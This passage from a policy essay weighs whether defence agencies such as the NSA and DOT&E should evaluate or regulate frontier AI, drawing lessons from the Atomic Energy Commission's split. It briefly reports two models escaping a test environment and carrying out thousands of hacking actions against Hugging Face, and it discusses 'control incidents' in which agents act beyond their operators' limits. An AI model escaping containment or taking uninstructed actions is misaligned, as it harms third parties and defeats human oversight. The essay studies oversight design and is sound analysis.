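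Some secrecy is necessary, but in these cases it covers much more than test questions and weapon details. Tech Policy Press suggests that the US government could explain in unclassified form which kinds of ability make a model "covered", what standard of evidence applies and how the NSA's director decides. A Semafor columnist offers a milder explanation for the hidden framework: the field is as young as aviation was in the 1920s, and there is not much to hide yet. If so, publishing the framework would do little harm, and outside researchers could help improve it.

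Almost every body in the table is short of specialists. The NSA is the main exception, which is the best practical reason for giving it work that CAISI's few dozen technical staff could not handle. New duties do not always bring new money, and the Congressional Research Service points out that the June 2026 order relies on existing budgets. Because the shortage affects civilian and military bodies alike, it is a reason to pay testers more rather than to favour either kind of agency.

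Rapid changes in models are a bigger problem for some tests than for others. Software can run a set of hacking tasks on a new model overnight, so the NSA and the civilian institutes can roughly keep up. The problem is worst for the military's own AI, because its testers need to watch people use it, and a trial with officers takes weeks however fast the model is. AI agents add to the work because testers must examine every step as well as the result. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that a tester who checked only whether an agent had booked the right flight could miss a huge mistake along the way.

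Defence bodies also tend to look only for threats to security. According to the Center for American Progress's summary, the 2026 International AI Safety Report divides the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic effects such as mass job losses. The NSA's benchmark covers one kind of misuse, and DOT&E looks for malfunctions mainly in weapons. Few people would want a defence ministry to assess job losses, but the omission of privacy is more serious. Hickok notes that the June order does not mention privacy, although the NSA gets early access to models trained on huge amounts of data about ordinary people.

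Even within security, testing leaves gaps. In July 2026 two of OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions over five days, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). A benchmark of hacking skill would show that a model could do this, but not whether it would do so without instructions. Nor would the benchmark protect anyone while the developer was still testing the model.

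The NSA has begun to look at this problem. In October 2026 it joined NIST and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent breaks its operator's limits by taking significant actions that nobody instructed, and it recommends independent external auditors. The narrow scope of the NSA's review therefore comes from the June order, and officials could widen it.

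### Should defence agencies evaluate AI?

The strongest argument for defence evaluators is that they know things others are not allowed to know. The NNSA could tell which answers about bomb design were dangerous, which Anthropic could not easily have found out lawfully. The NSA knows how the best human hackers work. But this knowledge can be useful outside the agency that holds it. The NNSA shared its list of warning signs with Anthropic, and CAISI's agreements let specialists from other agencies join its tests. So the need for secret knowledge justifies giving defence agencies a part in the testing, but not control over it.

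Defence agencies also have cleared staff and secure buildings, which matter a great deal for nuclear weapons and for tests on military networks. But federally funded research centres have them too, so a government can get them without leaving the decision to a ministry that wants the system.

Armed forces have also long tested equipment under realistic conditions. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* argues that the standards in Directive 3000.09 should be the baseline for approving frontier models in any critical military task. Those standards would be a good starting point, but no weapon is publicly known to have gone through the directive's senior review. DOT&E's practices of keeping test data secret and barring contractors from running operational tests may be more useful to copy.

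A defence ministry's buying power helps it get access to a model. CAISI has to ask a developer for an unreleased model, while the Pentagon can make access a condition of a purchase. So far the Pentagon has used this power mainly to obtain briefings and forecasts, and it has not published a measure of how accurately the models do its work.

Supporters of the NSA's role also value speed. The NSA could start quickly because it already had the experts. IAPS, the think tank that proposed a cross-department team for assessing models, welcomed the June order as a step towards institutions that can detect AI crises and recover from them.

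The main argument against using defence agencies as evaluators is that outsiders find it hard to correct the agencies' mistakes. Critics of CAISI's report on DeepSeek complained about its private benchmarks, but they had a score and a method to dispute. They have no comparable NSA report on a named model. Outsiders could criticise the memo on Anthropic only because the company sued.

Together, the cases support having defence agencies evaluate the military's own AI, since no other body has the troops, equipment and secret data for a realistic trial. For AI on general sale, the cases support lending defence specialists to a civilian evaluator.

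### Should they regulate it?

The arguments about regulation differ from those about evaluation because a regulator's mistakes do more harm. A second test can correct a wrong score within days, but a wrong order can keep a product out of a market for months before a court rules on it. Judge Lin's final ruling on the ban on Anthropic came six months after Trump and Hegseth announced it, and the litigation continued into late November. A regulator therefore needs published conditions, reasons for its decisions and a route for appeals, and defence agencies are used to working without these.

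The case for defence regulators is strong within the armed forces, because civilian law often excludes military AI and there may be no binding rules unless the ministry sets them. The DSA's record shows that an internal regulator can stop dangerous activities and publish blunt criticism of its own ministry, though it cannot make commanders pay for repairs.

A defence ministry can use its buying power to bind its suppliers quickly, without a new regulatory agency. This works more fairly when Congress sets the conditions in advance, as section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence act begins to do. It can work badly when a secretary improvises a penalty during a negotiation, as happened in the Anthropic case. In either form, it cannot bind developers that do not sell to the military.

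The case for defence regulation of AI on general sale is much weaker. Just Security warns that an ambitious use of the June order could let the White House, federal agencies and a few developers control the market for new AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how decisions about who may use a model are quietly moving out of open politics and into national security. None of the eight cases shows a defence agency openly regulating AI on general sale under a clear statute. The Gottheimer and Lawler bill would come closest, because companies would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations.

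### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has already tried having one agency both develop a dangerous technology and regulate it. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to control and develop nuclear weapons. In 1954 a new act opened nuclear power to private companies. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, an official history, write that the act required the AEC to continue the weapons programme, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards, and that these three jobs proved incompatible.

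Fear of falling behind made promoting nuclear power urgent. In 1953 Thomas Murray, one of the AEC's five commissioners, warned that the Soviet Union might win a "nuclear power race". Companies were interested but hesitant, because reactors would be expensive and an accident could ruin them.

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a complex reactor that produces more fuel than it uses. The site in Michigan was within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported internally that there was "insufficient information" to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June, before the AEC had decided whether to allow construction, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August.

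Murray told Congress about the experts' doubts the next day. When the governor of Michigan asked for their report, the AEC refused. It offered its congressional oversight committee a copy only if the members kept it confidential. The AEC's own staff were more optimistic than the outside experts, because the companies had promised to do further tests. On 2 August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, with Murray against. They made the permit conditional on settling the safety questions before the reactor could operate. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit in such circumstances, but said that waiting might "delay a very important program".

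The committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, asked his staff whether to split the AEC. They advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. In 1957 Congress instead gave the outside experts a permanent legal role, made their reports on reactor licences public and required public hearings. In 1961 the AEC moved its regulatory staff under a director who answered directly to the commissioners. These reforms were sensible and resemble several of today's proposals for AI. However, the same commissioners still made the final decision.

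The AEC's regulatory remit was also narrow. In the 1960s nuclear plants released hot water into rivers and lakes, which could harm fish. The AEC said it had no legal power over hazards other than radiation, and the courts agreed. But it also opposed bills to give it that power unless coal and oil plants faced the same rules, because it feared that nuclear power would lose business. A regulator without a product to promote would have had less reason to oppose a wider remit.

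By 1971 the AEC's handling of emergency cooling systems had damaged its reputation further. After one such system failed in tests, the agency rushed out interim safety rules, partly to avoid delaying new licences. Some scientists at its own laboratories shared the critics' doubts. Public hearings on the rules lasted 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcripts. Walker and Wellock do not portray the AEC as careless, and credit its staff with imposing strict requirements against the industry's wishes. But because the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, the public could no longer tell which role lay behind its reassurances.

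#### What the split solved

By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to develop and regulate it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Critics wanted stricter safety rules, while President Nixon had asked for a separate licensing agency during the energy crisis, presumably to approve plants faster. President Ford signed the law separating the two roles on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). It gave regulation to the NRC and development to an agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

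The split solved the problem of the Michigan permit. The NRC has the final say on civilian reactor safety, and colleagues whose job is to get reactors built can no longer overrule its safety officials. Companies and the public also know that the NRC's task is safety. However, the NRC does not license the weapons programme, which went to the development agency.

#### What it did not solve

The NRC's independence did not enable it to foresee every accident. On 28 March 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread the signs. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. Regulators and the industry had assumed that the most likely cause of such an accident was a break in a large pipe. After the accident, the NRC set up an office to study operating data and stationed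 at least two inspectors at each plant. The accident is good evidence for creating the repository of failures and near misses that senators want for autonomous weapons.

The NRC did not become independent of politicians either. Stein points out in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that presidents have always appointed its commissioners and approved its budget. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies like the NRC to submit their regulatory decisions to the White House, and in June he dismissed a commissioner whose term ran until 2029. An official from Trump's cost-cutting programme reportedly said he expected the NRC to "rubberstamp" reactor designs the Energy Department had already approved. That would return much of the decision to the Energy Department, the successor to the agency that promoted nuclear power.

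Stein puts more weight on the layers of review inside the NRC than on complete independence, which he thinks was never the aim. The NRC's staff assess a reactor, outside experts review it in public, and the commissioners then vote. Staff who disagree can force a review of their concerns. These layers make it harder to hide a bad decision, even when a president has chosen the people who make it.

The NRC can also be slow. Since 2019 its commissioners have taken an average of 270 days to vote on policies and rules, although their own procedures allow 18 to 60. AI companies may replace a model in less time than the average vote takes.

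#### How far the comparison holds

The Pentagon and the NSA most closely resemble the AEC. Both want AI to be used, face the pressure of a race, assess some of AI's risks, and withhold findings from people who could question them. CAISI has a milder form of the AEC's conflict because it is formally part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business.

The comparison is weaker in three respects. The AEC could legally refuse a licence, whereas the NSA's review is formally voluntary. The government invented nuclear power and employed many of its experts, but most experts on frontier models work for the companies, so a new regulator would find it even harder to recruit than Anderson's staff expected in 1956. A reactor stays in one place for decades, while anyone can copy an open-weight model. A split like the one in 1974 would separate the evaluator from the customer, but it would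 not give the evaluator enough staff or make it fast enough.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would encourage research and share the benefits of AI while also checking that countries followed safety rules. The AEC's history is a warning against combining these roles, but an international body cannot order countries to join, and benefits such as access to advanced chips would give them a reason to accept inspections. A national government can pass a law, so it has less need to combine the roles.

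### One model under four designs

Suppose an American company has developed a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. It also recommends force more often than rival models do in simulated crises. The company wants to sell it to the public, and the Pentagon wants it for officers who plan operations. A criminal might use it to break into a hospital's computers, and a commander might follow its advice and start an unnecessary war.

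#### A defence evaluator with no veto

The NSA's hackers would very probably notice the model's skill with software. Another office, such as DOT&E, would have to test the model with planning staff to discover its tendency to escalate.

Those trials could take longer than the Pentagon's 30-day target for deploying a new model. Suppose that officers choose to escalate in 20% of exercises without the model and in 40% with it. Testers would need about 80 exercises of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At four a day, the 160 exercises would take 40 days. For the next model, testers could reuse the 80 exercises without AI and finish in 20 days.

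This design could detect both risks if the evaluators had enough staff, but it would not prevent either, because the secretary could still deploy the model and the company could still release it despite the results. DOT&E would have to include its findings in its annual report to Congress, while the NSA has no similar duty under the June order.

#### A civilian lead with defence specialists

In this design, the company would give CAISI a version of the model with weaker safeguards, and NSA specialists would add secret hacking tasks. CAISI would tell the company what the model could do, so that the company could strengthen its safeguards and warn the owners of vulnerable software. The NSA specialists might still want the model for their own work, but they would not control how long the government kept it. This is the best of the four designs for dealing with the criminal.

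CAISI would probably miss the danger to the commander. It could run a benchmark of crisis decisions like the one from CSIS, but it would not know how the Pentagon's planners used the answers. The company could also refuse to take part unless Congress made testing compulsory.

#### An independent regulator inside the ministry

A body like the DSA, with new powers over military AI, would ask the planners for evidence that someone had run the 160 exercises, without having to run them itself. It would suspend the model's use if the evidence was missing or alarming. This design is the most likely to protect the commander, because the regulator could act before the model influenced a real decision.

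A defence agency acting as regulator would do little about criminals' use of a model, because it could keep the model off military networks but could not stop the company from selling it to everyone else. The agency's authority would also depend on the defence secretary, who could change its charter or cut its staff.

#### Outside assessors

Outside assessors would mainly catch mistakes in other people's tests. In a 20-task test, a borderline model has about a 41% chance of escaping the NSA's label by luck. If an outside team set 20 tasks of its own and either result could lead to the label, the chance would fall to about 17%. The assessors could check the crisis exercises in the same way, but only if their contract covered those exercises.

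The assessors' independence would depend on who hired them. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists favours would rely on the Pentagon. The federation's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* offers a possible alternative, a federally funded centre that would work for the Commerce Department. It could check the NSA's results without relying on money from the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA.

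AI companies can also hire assessors themselves. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed a White House accord that commits them to audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord would cover more companies than the Pentagon's contracts do, but it is voluntary. The Associated Press notes that the companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them.

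#### Combining the designs

A civilian lead for public releases and a regulator inside the ministry for military use would together cover misuse by criminals and use by commanders. Outside assessors could check the work of both. The two bodies would have to share their results, because the ministry's network defenders need to know how well a model can hack, and civilian officials who use it in a diplomatic crisis need to know how prone it is to escalate. The 2024 memorandum required agencies to send their results to the civilian institute, but that duty lapsed with the memorandum.
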